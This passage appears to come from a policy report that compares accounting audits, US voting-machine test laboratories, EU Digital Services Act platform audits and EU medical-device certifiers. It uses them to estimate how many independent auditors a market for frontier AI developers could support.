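The simplest rival explanation is that the firms merged for their own business reasons. Partners told GAO that their clients were expanding abroad and that merging was the quickest way to follow them. Ernst & Whinney had offices around the Pacific, which Arthur Young lacked. Price Waterhouse was strong in South America, and Coopers & Lybrand in Europe. The partners also wanted to share the cost of new computer systems, because a partnership cannot raise money on the stock market.

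One study that GAO cites found that the average audit fee, adjusted for inflation, fell from $3.4 million in 1989 to $2.8 million in 1997. This is evidence against the view that the mergers that reduced eight large firms to six weakened competition. But some experts believed that firms were selling audits cheaply to win consulting work, which grew from 11% of the largest firms' revenue in 1975 to 45% in 1998. Low audit fees may therefore be a poor measure of how hard the firms were competing.

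Cost advantages alone might also explain the concentration, even without firms competing on quality. GAO ran a model in which clients choose auditors purely on price. It predicted that the Big Four would audit 96.3% of companies with assets above $250 million, and the actual figure in 2002 was 97%. But the model starts with the existing firms, so it doesn't explain why no fifth firm had grown large enough to join them.

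Many firms outside the top four did not want to audit large companies. Several of the largest among them told GAO that the risk of lawsuits and the cost of insurance made large companies less attractive than other clients. In the 2008 study, more than 70% of small and mid-sized firms said they were not trying to win large public companies as clients. The obstacle they named most often to expanding their public company work was a shortage of qualified staff. About 90% of large companies said they would not consider these firms because the firms lacked capacity. Each side's reluctance reinforces the other's, since firms have little reason to hire staff for clients who will not consider them.

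These explanations are compatible with Sutton's, and the evidence does not show how much each contributed. Global reach should be a much smaller obstacle in AI auditing, because an auditor of six developers does not need offices in a hundred countries. Reputation and liability could be just as serious as in financial auditing. They would favour established firms with plenty of capital, including the Big Four, some of which already audit online platforms.

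### Four firms and one real choice

Few large companies can choose among all four firms. Auditors may not check their own work, so American rules limit the other services a firm can sell to a company it audits. GAO describes a hypothetical oil company that wants to replace its Big Four auditor. A second Big Four firm is ruled out because it already runs the company's internal audits. A third works only with small oil companies and does not bid. That leaves one candidate, which probably knows it is the only one.

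In GAO's 2003 survey, 137 of 145 large companies said they had three or fewer alternatives to their current auditor. Most also wanted a firm that knew their industry, and in some industries two firms audited more than 70% of assets. In GAO's 2008 study, almost 60% of large companies thought they had too few firms to choose from. Some had taken steps to keep at least one other firm eligible to audit them. AI developers could do the same by keeping one capable auditor free of consulting contracts, but with only two or three auditors in the market, that would mean buying no advice from most of them.

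Gerakos and Syverson used companies' choices of auditor to infer how much each company valued having a particular firm available. They estimated that losing one of the Big Four as an option would cost American clients $1.2–1.8 billion a year, or 11–16% of the audit fees they paid in 2010. Weaker competition could also raise fees by $0.3–0.5 billion a year. A study of fees alone would therefore leave out most of the harm, which comes from losing a preferred auditor.

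They also estimated the cost of requiring companies to change auditors at fixed intervals, which reformers have often proposed to keep auditors independent. A change every ten years would cost clients $2.4–3.6 billion a year, and one every four years $4.3–5.5 billion. Both ranges exceed the estimated loss from having one fewer large firm. These estimates measure losses to clients, who may value an auditor for being undemanding as well as for being good. They leave out any gains or losses to investors and the public.

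### Attempts to create a fifth firm

British regulators first tried requiring large companies to put their audits out to tender regularly, under rules from the Competition Commission and the European Union adopted in the years after 2013. *Four ever* (2018), a review by the economics consultancy Oxera, concluded that the rules had failed to attract more competition from outside the Big Four. Grant Thornton had six FTSE 350 clients in both 2013 and 2016, and in 2018 it announced that it would leave the market for large audits. Regular tenders gave the Big Four more chances to take clients from each other, but did little to make smaller firms capable of auditing large companies.

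After Carillion, a large construction and outsourcing company, collapsed in January 2018, the government looked for stronger measures. In 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority, which had replaced the Competition Commission, recommended joint audits for most FTSE 350 companies. Two firms, at least one from outside the Big Four, would divide the work, sign the opinion together and both be liable for it. Ministers later preferred shared audits, in which a Big Four firm signs the opinion and a smaller firm audits part of the company, such as some of its subsidiaries. Both arrangements give smaller firms experience with large clients before they have to audit one alone.

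Critics replied that two firms cost more than one and that each might leave a problem for the other to catch. A shared audit reduces that risk because one firm remains responsible for the whole audit. But it does less for the smaller firm's reputation, since that firm's name is not on the opinion. AI developers could try a similar arrangement, with a new auditor examining protection against theft while an established one covers everything else.

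The Competition and Markets Authority also wanted the Big Four to run their audit and consulting businesses with separate managers and accounts, so that auditors wouldn't go easy on a client to protect consulting fees. An auditor whose sister business advises the client would still have a conflict, so only a full break-up would free more firms to bid. Auditors object that they rely on tax and valuation specialists from the consulting side.

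A more drastic idea is to break each large firm into several auditors. People interviewed for GAO's 2008 study feared that the new firms would lack the scale and expertise that large audits require. Sutton's model also suggests that if clients still pay for quality, the new firms would start outspending each other again, and some would fail or merge. GAO also considered limits on auditors' liability, outside investors for smaller firms and a shared pool of technical experts. None of the proposals had wide support, and GAO saw no compelling need for immediate action.

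Most of the British plans were never carried out. The Big Four did start running their audit practices separately, under an agreement with the FRC that needed no new law. The government shelved its reform bill in November 2023 (City AM, *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to ‘avoid’ costs on firms*), and the next government revived it. On 20 January 2026 ministers abandoned it, saying it would be too costly for large companies (ICAEW, *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill*, 2026). By then, shared audits had "long since faded from discussion" (AB magazine, *Government reneges on audit reform*).

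Smaller firms have nevertheless increased their share of FTSE 350 audits, from 6% in 2020 to 13% in 2024, though the share did not change in 2024. The FRC now offers them lighter inspections in 2026 and 2027 if they invest in their quality systems. Mergers may also help. Kitto (2019), in *The Effects of Non-Big 4 Mergers on Audit Efficiency*, found that small and mid-sized American firms attracted larger clients after merging. When the merging firms worked in the same local market, they also needed fewer hours per audit, with no sign of lower quality. GAO's 2003 simulations suggested that merged firms would still be too small to compete seriously for the largest clients, and Kitto's findings do not contradict this.

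*Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the firm is trying to return to large British audits, which it left after being fined for shortcomings in its work, and that it wants tougher regulation to help it compete. Australia is considering whether to break up the Big Four, according to Jha's *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'* (July 2026).

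## Voting-machine testing laboratories in the United States

The laboratories that test American voting machines depend on fewer than ten active manufacturers, while accounting firms can look for clients among thousands of companies. The laboratories' market is therefore much closer in size to the one for frontier AI audits. The number of laboratories qualified to test voting machines fell from five in late 2008 to two today.

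### How certification works

In 2002, after the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act, which created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC). This small federal agency writes guidelines for voting systems, the machines and software that record and count votes. The EAC certifies systems that meet its guidelines, but private laboratories test them. Federal law doesn't require certification, but according to Clear Ballot, a manufacturer, 38 states and the District of Columbia use some part of the federal programme. A company that wants to sell nationwide can therefore hardly avoid the programme.

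A laboratory needs approval from two agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) inspects its staff, equipment and methods, and recommends it to the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) if it passes. The EAC's commissioners then vote on whether to accredit it. Under the EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026), a laboratory must carry insurance and show in audited accounts that its assets exceed its liabilities. Every year it must also collect details of its testers' finances and outside work. NIST inspects it again after one year and then every two years.

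According to NIST's *Voting System Testing Labs That Have Applied to NVLAP* (2010), two of the first laboratories, iBeta and CIBER, waited 11 and 21 months to be recommended for approval. SysTest and Wyle could start earlier under a temporary scheme from July 2006, described in the EAC's *Interim Accreditation*. CIBER also applied to that scheme, unsuccessfully.

The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and pays it. The laboratory writes a test plan for the EAC to approve, runs the tests and sends its report to the EAC, which decides whether to certify the system. Manufacturers typically pay about $1 million for tests of a new system, according to the EAC's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026). A system may have to meet about 1,200 requirements, many of which apply to several components, so a laboratory may run 6,000 to 8,000 tests.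 The EAC (2012) put the usual time at 8 to 12 months for a new system and one to three months for a modified one, though some systems had taken two years or longer.

Testing one recent system, Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard, took more than 6,000 hours of laboratory staff time. If Hart paid the typical fee, the laboratory earned at most $167 an hour. The hypothetical AI auditing firm, with fifteen employees who each cost $400,000 a year, would lose money at that rate, because an hour of one employee's time costs it about $220.

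### Six laboratories since 2007

By June 2007 the EAC had accredited iBeta, SysTest and InfoGard, according to Route Fifty's *Commission taps third lab for vote tests* (2007). Wyle and CIBER were on an EAC list by early November 2008. Only Pro V&V has joined the market since then.

| Laboratory | Accredited | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| SysTest, now SLI Compliance | February 2007 | Suspended from 31 October 2008 to 5 March 2009; still accredited |
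| iBeta | February 2007 | Expired by January 2019 |
| InfoGard | June 2007 | Expired in November 2008 |
| Wyle, later NTS Huntsville | Between September 2007 and November 2008 | Still testing in December 2013; expired by January 2019 |
| CIBER | Between June and November 2008 | Still accredited in March 2009; expired by January 2019 |
| Pro V&V | February 2015 | Still accredited |

Five of the six laboratories were in Huntsville, Alabama, or in or near Denver. Pro V&V opened in Huntsville, where Wyle and CIBER already had laboratories. This suggests that people with the right experience are easier to find there.

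The next table shows the laboratories alongside their clients. Its dates come from the EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026), which lists 88 systems, most of them new versions of older ones. Certificates are an imperfect measure of demand because they come months or years after the work begins, and the list leaves out systems that manufacturers later withdrew.

| Years | Systems certified | Average per year | Manufacturers with a certified system | Accredited laboratories |
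|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | 6 | 2.0 | 4 | Four in March 2009 |
| 2012–2016 | 26 | 5.2 | 5 | At least two in 2013 |
| 2017–2020 | 39 | 9.8 | 6 | Two by January 2019 |
| 2021–2025 | 17 | 3.4 | 6 | Two |

The market had the most laboratories when there was the least testing work. All five original laboratories had qualified, and InfoGard had already left, before the EAC certified its first system in February 2009. From 2009 to 2011, the EAC issued only two certificates a year, with as many as four laboratories in the market. According to the EAC (2024), six test campaigns ended without a certificate in those years, five of them for one manufacturer, Election Systems & Software (ES&S).

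InfoGard, iBeta, Wyle and CIBER all let their accreditation expire, and the EAC did not revoke it. The most likely reason is too little work, although some may have found better-paid testing elsewhere. The EAC certified 13 systems in 2018, its busiest year, but by then only about two laboratories remained, and no new ones entered the market.

### Long waits and sudden rushes

Local governments tend to buy voting machines when federal money arrives. Congress gave states $3.65 billion after the 2002 law, and officials then mostly put off new purchases until 2014–2016. Another $1.2 billion came between 2018 and 2020, and purchases have fallen since. New guidelines also bunch demand, because manufacturers have to design machines to meet them and buyers may wait for those machines.

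The EAC adopted version 2.0 of its guidelines in February 2021, and the first laboratory qualified to test against it in December 2022. In 2024 the EAC certified one system, an update to an older ES&S product. The first system passed version 2.0 testing in July 2025. Between 19 February and 23 April 2026, the EAC accepted applications for the first version 2.0 systems from Liberty Vote, ES&S and Unisyn. All three companies had chosen Pro V&V as their laboratory, according to the EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026).

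A laboratory that hires enough people for a rush like this has to pay them through the next quiet period. If it doesn't hire them, its clients wait. Clear Ballot says that the two laboratories can handle only a limited number of systems at once, and that each manufacturer may have only one system in federal testing at a time. A laboratory therefore can't fill a quiet year by testing two systems from a willing client at the same time.

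Six manufacturers have submitted a system for version 2.0 since February 2023. At $1 million per system, testing them would bring in $6 million over nearly four years, or about $800,000 a year for each of the two laboratories. That pays for four engineers at $200,000 each, with nothing left for premises or insurance. New systems alone would therefore support only a very small laboratory, but laboratories also earn money from testing modified systems and from state tests.

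A new standard sometimes brings testing laboratories almost no work. The EAC adopted version 1.1 of its guidelines in 2015 but never certified a system under it. The EAC reported in 2026 that manufacturers had submitted no systems for testing to version 1.1, though its list of terminated campaigns includes two. SLI's accreditation still covers version 1.1, according to NVLAP's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2025).

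Higher sales of voting machines would not give laboratories more work, because a laboratory tests each design once, however many copies the manufacturer sells. The EAC estimates that replacing all the country's voting machines in 2028 would cost $2.71 billion. The $6 million for testing the six new systems is about 0.2% of that. Similarly, AI developers' revenue can grow quickly without creating any new clients for auditors.

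### Income from other tests

SLI can spread its costs over other work. It belongs to Gaming Laboratories International, which tests gambling equipment, and SLI Compliance's *Election Technology Testing* advertises services for local election offices as well as manufacturers. Owners with other income can keep a voting laboratory open through a quiet year, but they can also close it more easily because they can move its engineers to other work.

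The EAC also lets laboratories avoid some fixed costs. Laboratories must do most of the software, security and accuracy tests themselves, but they may send machines to other accredited laboratories for electrical, environmental and cryptographic tests, so they don't need their own climate chambers. AI auditors could similarly save money by sharing a secure facility or hiring a specialist biology team for part of an audit.

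The EAC limits what a laboratory can sell to the manufacturers whose systems it tests. A laboratory that helps prepare a system for certification may not also test that system for the EAC. While it is testing a manufacturer's system, it may have no other contract with that manufacturer except for state or federal certification tests. The laboratory therefore has to earn most of its additional income from other customers.

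### When the EAC suspended SysTest

The EAC suspended SysTest's accreditation on 31 October 2008. It approved the laboratory's plan to fix the problems on 19 November and lifted the suspension on 5 March 2009. InfoGard's accreditation expired in the same week that the suspension started, so the number of laboratories able to take new work fell from five to three.

SysTest survived its suspension and still tests voting machines, now under the name SLI. The EAC could manage without it during the suspension because three other laboratories remained. In November 2026 each of the two remaining laboratories had four of the eight systems on the EAC's list, so suspending either one would have delayed half of them. Manufacturers could not readily move those systems to the other laboratory, because the rules now require special permission to change laboratories during testing.

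### Why the EAC allows manufacturers to pay

A laboratory that fails a system delays its client's sales, and the client can take its next system to the other laboratory. Losing a client would hurt the laboratory's business, because ES&S alone accounts for 30 of the 88 certified systems (34%). ES&S already deals with both laboratories, having named Pro V&V as the laboratory for two of its upcoming systems and SLI for a third.

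The EAC nevertheless does not count a contract for certification tests as a conflict of interest. Its rules describe this work as a laboratory's duty, "not an outside financial interest". Instead, they require a laboratory to refuse any payment that depends on the result, keep written records of discussions about money and report attempts at improper influence. They also require a manufacturer that abandons a test and later resubmits the same system to return to the same laboratory.

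These rules stop a manufacturer from shopping around for a better result on one system. They do much less to stop it from choosing the other laboratory for its next system. The EAC's review of every test plan and report offers more protection, because a careless laboratory still has to convince the EAC, which the manufacturer does not pay. AI auditors would have more reason to resist a client if a public body reviewed their work in the same way.

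### Would a third laboratory survive?

A handful of manufacturers have kept two laboratories in business since at least January 2019. This shows that a market with fewer than ten clients can support more than one tester, even when demand is irregular and a large job brings in only about $1 million. Two may also be about as many as these manufacturers can support. Pro V&V entered in 2015, but by January 2019 there were again only two laboratories, so Pro V&V seems in effect to have replaced Wyle.

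The voting-machine case doesn't show how many clients each laboratory needs. It is a single market, whereas Bresnahan and Reiss studied 202 towns, and the number of manufacturers with newly certified systems has stayed between four and six in each period since 2009. The number of laboratories fell from five to two with little change in the number of clients, so we can't infer a threshold from these figures. It is also unclear whether either remaining laboratory could survive on testing voting machines alone.

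The accreditation process could also be keeping out a third laboratory that would be profitable. In July 2026 President Trump dismissed all the EAC's commissioners (Huseman, 2026, *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency*). This left the EAC without a quorum, so it could not hold the vote needed to accredit a new laboratory. The two existing laboratories could keep their accreditation without a quorum under rules from four months earlier. Certification also continued, and VotingWorks (2026), a non-profit manufacturer, announced in September that its system had passed.

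AI auditors could have steadier work than voting-machine laboratories. Voting-machine manufacturers pay for tests when they have a new or modified system, sometimes after waiting years for new guidelines, while Illinois will require large frontier developers to buy an audit every year. If both markets had the same number of clients and total spending, AI auditors would have fewer idle months to pay for.

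## Yearly audits of the largest online platforms in the EU

The largest online platforms in the European Union must buy an audit every year, so their auditors don't face the long gaps between jobs that voting-machine laboratories do. The audit requirement comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on illegal content, advertising, child safety and other risks on websites and apps. About two dozen services have to comply with the requirement, including Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and Wikipedia. As in frontier AI, there are few buyers and the standards are still being developed.

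### What Article 37 requires

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, can designate as very large any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 37 then requires the company to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. According to the Commission, the first report is due a year after the rules for very large services begin to apply, and the company must publish it within three months of receiving it. Companies may redact confidential passages but must justify each redaction. Zornetta (2026) counts these audits among the law's most significant innovations, because critics had long seen platforms' own transparency reports as public relations.

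An auditor checks the company against each of its duties under the DSA and against any code of conduct it has signed. Many duties are narrow, such as giving users a point of contact or labelling advertisements. Articles 34 and 35 are much broader and require the company to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, for instance to public health, political debate or basic rights. Nobody has settled how much a company must do to comply with these two articles. Auditors of frontier developers will have the same difficulty with safety policies.

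The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Auditors may ask for internal documents, databases, algorithms and test environments, and may interview staff. They must reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that they have missed no errors or omissions. For each duty, their conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

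A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. In 2025 Deloitte found that Zalando, a German online fashion shop, had met 71 requirements, partly met four and completely failed none, while 19 others had not come up during the year. The four partly met requirements were enough to make the overall opinion in Zalando's *Independent Practitioner’s Assurance Report* negative. Nineteen of the 23 services audited that year received negative overall opinions. A result this common is unlikely to embarrass a company, so the conclusions on individual duties are more informative.

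Tremau, which sells software and advice to online platforms, lists the main conditions for an auditor's independence. An auditor may not sell the company other services in the 12 months before or after the audit. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The Commission's regulation counts advice on internal controls, staff training and private tests of content moderation as other services. It does not count auditing the company's accounts, so a company can hire the same firm for both audits. This helps the Big Four accounting firms, which already audit most large companies.

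Several firms may share an audit. Each must be independent, but they can combine their skills, so a small specialist could examine the algorithms while an accounting firm does the rest. DSA auditors don't need a licence, so new firms avoid the long wait for approval that some voting-machine laboratories had, but the platform itself must verify that its own auditor is independent and competent before hiring it.

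### Five auditors for 13 companies

In late 2024, platforms published the first audit reports, on 19 services. The services belonged to 13 companies, because Google had five of them and Meta and Microsoft had two each. The main account of what changed in the second year comes from Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

| Auditor | Services, 2024 | Companies, 2024 | Services, 2025 |
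|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | 5 (Google, Meta, Apple, Pinterest, Snap) | At least 10 |
| Deloitte | 4 | 3 (Microsoft, Booking.com, Zalando) | At least 4 |
| KPMG | 3 | 3 (Alibaba, Amazon, TikTok) | At least 2 |
| FTI Consulting | 1 | 1 (X) | At least 1 |
| Holistic AI | 1 | 1 (Wikimedia Foundation) | At least 1 |
| BDO | 0 | 0 | At least 1 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 23 |

The 2025 figures for each firm are minimums because they leave out three services first audited that year and Alibaba's marketplace AliExpress, which has a new auditor that Albert does not name.

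EY carried out 53% of the first audits, but half of its ten were for Google. It audited 38% of the companies. The number of companies is a better measure of competition than the number of audits, because Google, Meta and Microsoft each hired one firm for all their services. EY, Deloitte and KPMG together audited 11 of the 13 companies, while PwC, the other Big Four firm, audited none. FTI and Holistic AI audited one each.

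In 2025, platforms published 23 audit reports. Reports for the marketplace Temu and the pornography site XNXX were missing in December, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). At least six firms were doing audits, and EY did at least 43% of the 23. Of the 19 services from the first round, only AliExpress and X changed auditors. A firm that has spent months learning a company's systems can probably repeat the audit more cheaply than a rival can start one, so newly designated services may be a new audit firm's best chance to win work.

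The third round is still under way. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that some companies had yet to publish on 1 December 2026. By then, FTI was in its second year of auditing Pornhub.

### Why so many firms could enter

Nobody had done an audit like this before the law took effect, but accounting firms had people and methods they could reuse. Deloitte, for example, has an internet regulation team of experts in law, audit and regulation. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025), 17 of the 19 reports in the first round followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use to check things other than financial accounts. The exceptions were FTI's report on X and Holistic AI's report on Wikipedia. Most auditors also used a model report from the European Contact Group,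 an association of large accounting networks, so they didn't each have to design one.

The other entrants were more varied. FTI is a business consultancy, and Holistic AI is a small firm that specialises in AI. BDO, which replaced FTI at X, is an accounting network outside the Big Four and belongs to the European Contact Group.

For a firm like EY, whose other business already pays for its offices and reputation, the fixed cost of entering this market covers only additions such as training, a few technical specialists and time spent studying the law. This helps explain how 13 companies came to have five auditors, an average of 2.6 companies per auditor, with two of the five serving only one client each. An auditor with no other business might need many more clients. EY could also lose Google without much harm, unlike a firm that depends on two clients.

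Both smaller entrants stayed after the first round. Holistic AI kept Wikipedia as a client, and FTI lost X but audited Pornhub. Their reasons for staying are not public, but both sell other services, so one audit a year may be enough for them. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, may have wanted an auditor that was cheaper than the Big Four or knew more about software.

Holistic AI does not seem to have kept its client by being lenient. According to The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's community newspaper, the firm recommended separate terms of use for EU readers in its first audit, which the foundation appears to have declined. That audit contained no negative conclusions, but a year later Wikipedia had a higher share of negative conclusions than any other service. The increase may be overstated, because the auditor judged whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each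 judgement to every requirement in the article, so one negative conclusion could count several times.

### Five or six months of work

Companies say little about what these audits cost. The Commission's rules require them to attach the audit contract to the report, but Zalando blacked out parts of its contract with Deloitte. Two of the audits each took more than five months. FTI Consulting (2024) started its audit of X on 17 March and finished on 26 August. Deloitte agreed terms with Zalando on 13 January 2025, gathered evidence from 26 February to 6 August and signed its report on 14 August.

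The first 19 audits were all due within eight days, from 28 August to 4 September 2024. A team that spends March to August on one platform cannot easily audit another in the same round, so a firm with three clients may need three teams. A specialist firm would then have to find other work for these teams in autumn and winter. This is less of a problem for accounting firms, because many of their clients need yearly accounts audited in winter and early spring. If a law gave all AI developers the same deadline, auditors would need more staff than if the deadlines were spread over the year.

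### What the auditors left out

In 2025, 43% of the audit reports reached a negative conclusion on the platform's duty to tell people promptly what it decided about content they had reported. But Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that most of the first reports, especially those by the Big Four, avoided the hardest questions.

Auditors gave no conclusion on some duties that the Commission was already investigating, including 14 of Facebook's duties (audited by EY) and six of TikTok's (audited by KPMG). EY reasoned that the Commission might have evidence EY had not seen. The European Contact Group had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel objects that Article 37 contains no exception for investigations, and that EY itself wrote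 that Facebook had cooperated fully. An outside opinion would be most useful on the duties under investigation.

Auditors also let platforms set much of the standard. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law, so where the law requires Facebook to handle complaints in a "timely" way, EY relied on Meta's own definition of 72 hours. The Commission's regulation partly encourages this by instructing auditors to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. Holznagel thinks the DSA itself has to be the standard. Otherwise a platform could pass by meeting a weak definition it wrote.

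Little of the testing resembled what an ordinary user or a determined critic might try. To check that Facebook confirms reports of illegal content, EY inspected a submission and saw that Facebook sent a confirmation. EY could have submitted many reports from different accounts and countries. It also declined to give an opinion on the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms, beyond what it needed to check specific duties. Its reason was that algorithms "may not consistently operate in accordance with their intended purpose", which seems a better reason to test them than to leave them out.

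When auditors examined how platforms assess their own risks, they mostly checked whether the company had a documented process, and rarely whether it had found the right risks. At AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

Auditors also treated similar cases differently. Some duties could not yet arise because the EU had not set up the bodies they depended on. Deloitte declined to give a conclusion on these for Zalando, while other auditors either left such duties out or gave positive conclusions on them. In 2025, EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram because of the many investigations into them. BDO faced the same difficulty at X but gave a negative overall opinion.

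KPMG, which has both conducted audits and reviewed the reports, blames some of these problems on the law and the platforms. It considers Articles 34 and 35 open to interpretation and wants more official guidance. It also says that platforms had little time to prepare for the first audits and often lacked reliable internal controls or records. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally said by December 2025 whether auditors may skip duties under investigation. The Commission's regulation describes audits as one source of information among several, so it may not expect them to settle difficult cases.

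In July 2025 the Commission clarified one of the vaguer duties by issuing guidelines on protecting children. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now measure themselves against these guidelines. Pornhub refused to introduce age checks across its whole site, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant for the second year running. Official guidelines make such a finding easier to defend, even though they are not legally binding.

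### X replaces its auditor

FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on how a platform had assessed and reduced its risks. Its 350-page report on X was the longest of the 19. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its content recommendations, advertising and moderation affected those risks. X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but could not produce the assessment. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on assessing and reducing risks, saying that the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view.

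X then hired BDO, which wrote the 86-page second report, X (2025). BDO gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation and no negative conclusions on any others. Within weeks the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA's transparency rules.

Albert thinks X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinion. Improvement can't explain why the negative conclusions on X's risk-assessment duties disappeared, because X had refused to change how it assessed its risks. Still, X may have improved in some areas, and a shorter report can be a good one. Across all platforms, the share of conclusions on individual duties that were negative fell from 11% to 6% in the second round, which could mean better compliance, easier audits or both. Unlike X, Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after a negative finding.

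### How similar is an audit of a frontier developer?

The commercial arrangement is close to the one Illinois has chosen for AI, but the work is less similar. A DSA audit checks whether a company met its legal duties over the past year. An audit of a frontier developer may also have to establish what a new model can do, perhaps before its release. That could require biologists or a secure room, which auditors don't need to check whether Facebook answered complaints within 72 hours. Most of the first DSA audits were closest to the lowest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe, at which auditors take much of the company's information on trust.

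If AI audits stay at that level, accounting firms could enter cheaply, and even six developers might have several auditors to choose from. But tests for dangerous abilities would add fixed costs that an accounting firm cannot avoid by reusing its existing staff and methods. DSA audits are also getting larger. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, the 2026 round is expected to cover a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data. This adds work for each client but no new clients, so it may lead to bigger audit teams rather than more audit firms.

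OpenAI will soon be a client in both markets. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The first 19 services had about four months between designation and the start of the rules. If OpenAI gets the same time, its first DSA audit would be due around December 2027, just before the Illinois duty begins. The audit will cover ChatGPT's duties as a search engine, so OpenAI could buy it from a firm that has never tested a frontier model.

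## European certifiers of medical devices after the rules were tightened

Unlike DSA auditors, firms that certify medical devices in the EU need a licence. The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017, made that licence much harder to get. This case shows how stricter entry requirements affect the number of firms when clients, here the device manufacturers, still have to buy certificates. Europe had too few certifiers for a few years, and then the number recovered.

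### What a notified body does

A notified body is a firm, usually private, that a government has authorised to check products against EU law. The name comes from the last step of authorisation, when a national authority notifies the Commission and the other member states that it has verified the firm, according to *Notification*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. About 50 notified bodies certify medical devices, out of 3,410 for all kinds of products, including toys and machinery, according to MedDeviceGuide, a website about device rules.

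Makers of low-risk devices such as plasters can declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. For anything riskier, from contact lenses to pacemakers, the manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body, which can be anywhere in the EU. The notified body inspects the company's quality management system, which covers how it designs, makes and checks its products. For the riskiest devices it also examines the technical and clinical evidence. A certificate lasts at most five years and requires yearly inspections, so each client provides a steadier income than a voting-machine manufacturer provides to a laboratory.

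### What made authorisation more expensive

The EU tightened the rules after French inspectors discovered in 2010 that a company called PIP had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified PIP, but its inspectors announced their visits, so PIP's staff could hide the silicone beforehand.

Notified bodies must now visit every certified manufacturer without warning at least once every five years. These visits are mostly a cost per client, which the notified body can add to the client's bill. Notified bodies also need permanent access to people with clinical expertise, preferably on their own payroll, and this is a fixed cost.

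Firms that certified devices under the old rules had to apply again. A national authority first examines the applicant's staff, methods and conflicts of interest. Experts from the Commission and other member states then join it for a "joint assessment", which includes a visit to the firm. The applicant must submit a plan for correcting any problems they find. RAPS, an association of product regulation professionals, reported that 24 applicants had submitted such plans by early 2020, up from 13 the previous May. MedDeviceGuide estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 24 months. A firm that later gives up loses much of what it spent on the process, because it cannot sell its authorisation.

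### A shortage when the new rules began

In the late 2010s, roughly 50 to 60 notified bodies could certify devices under the main old directive. Citeline's *More EU Notified Bodies Bite The Dust* reported that the number was already falling and would probably keep falling. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), published by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, gives 18 authorised bodies for 2020 and 25 for 2021, so fewer than half of the old number were authorised when the new rules began to apply in May 2021.

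The table shows Team-NB's yearly counts beside running totals of applications and certificates. The totals come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Survey results of the 20th NB survey* (2026), a study for the Commission.

| Date | Notified bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Between 18 and 25 | 2,721 | 340 |
| October 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
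| October 2023 | 42 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| October 2024 | 50 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| October 2025 | 52 | 33,107 | 17,507 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The last total for applications is lower than the one before because a few bodies changed how they count. The gap between applications and certificates is only a rough measure of the queue, because some 9,700 applications were for changes to existing certificates and one application can lead to several certificates. But with eight applications for every certificate in May 2021, the queue was plainly long. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* says that notified bodies had long been under pressure to do more assessments than they had the resources for.

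Certificates still take a long time. In February 2026, 62% of the bodies that had issued a certificate for a quality management system said it took 13 to 18 months after the contract was signed. Where the certificate also covered a particular product, 41% of bodies needed more than 18 months. Manufacturers cause some of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half of the applications they received were complete.

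Notified bodies rarely gave lack of capacity as a reason for turning a manufacturer away. The Austrian National Public Health Institute found 30 refusals for that reason, compared with 156 for devices that the body had no authority to certify. The figure of 30 probably understates the shortage, because the survey leaves out enquiries made before a formal application, when a busy body can tell a manufacturer to try elsewhere. A body's authorisation covers only certain types of device, so a manufacturer of heart valves may have far fewer than 52 bodies to choose from, just as a large company has fewer than four eligible accounting firms.

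### Moving the deadline

With so few certifiers, enforcing the original timetable would have forced many legal devices off the market, so the EU kept delaying it. In 2020 it postponed the start of the new rules by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. Certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. In 2023 the EU extended many of them to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, if the manufacturer applied for a new certificate by 26 May 2024.

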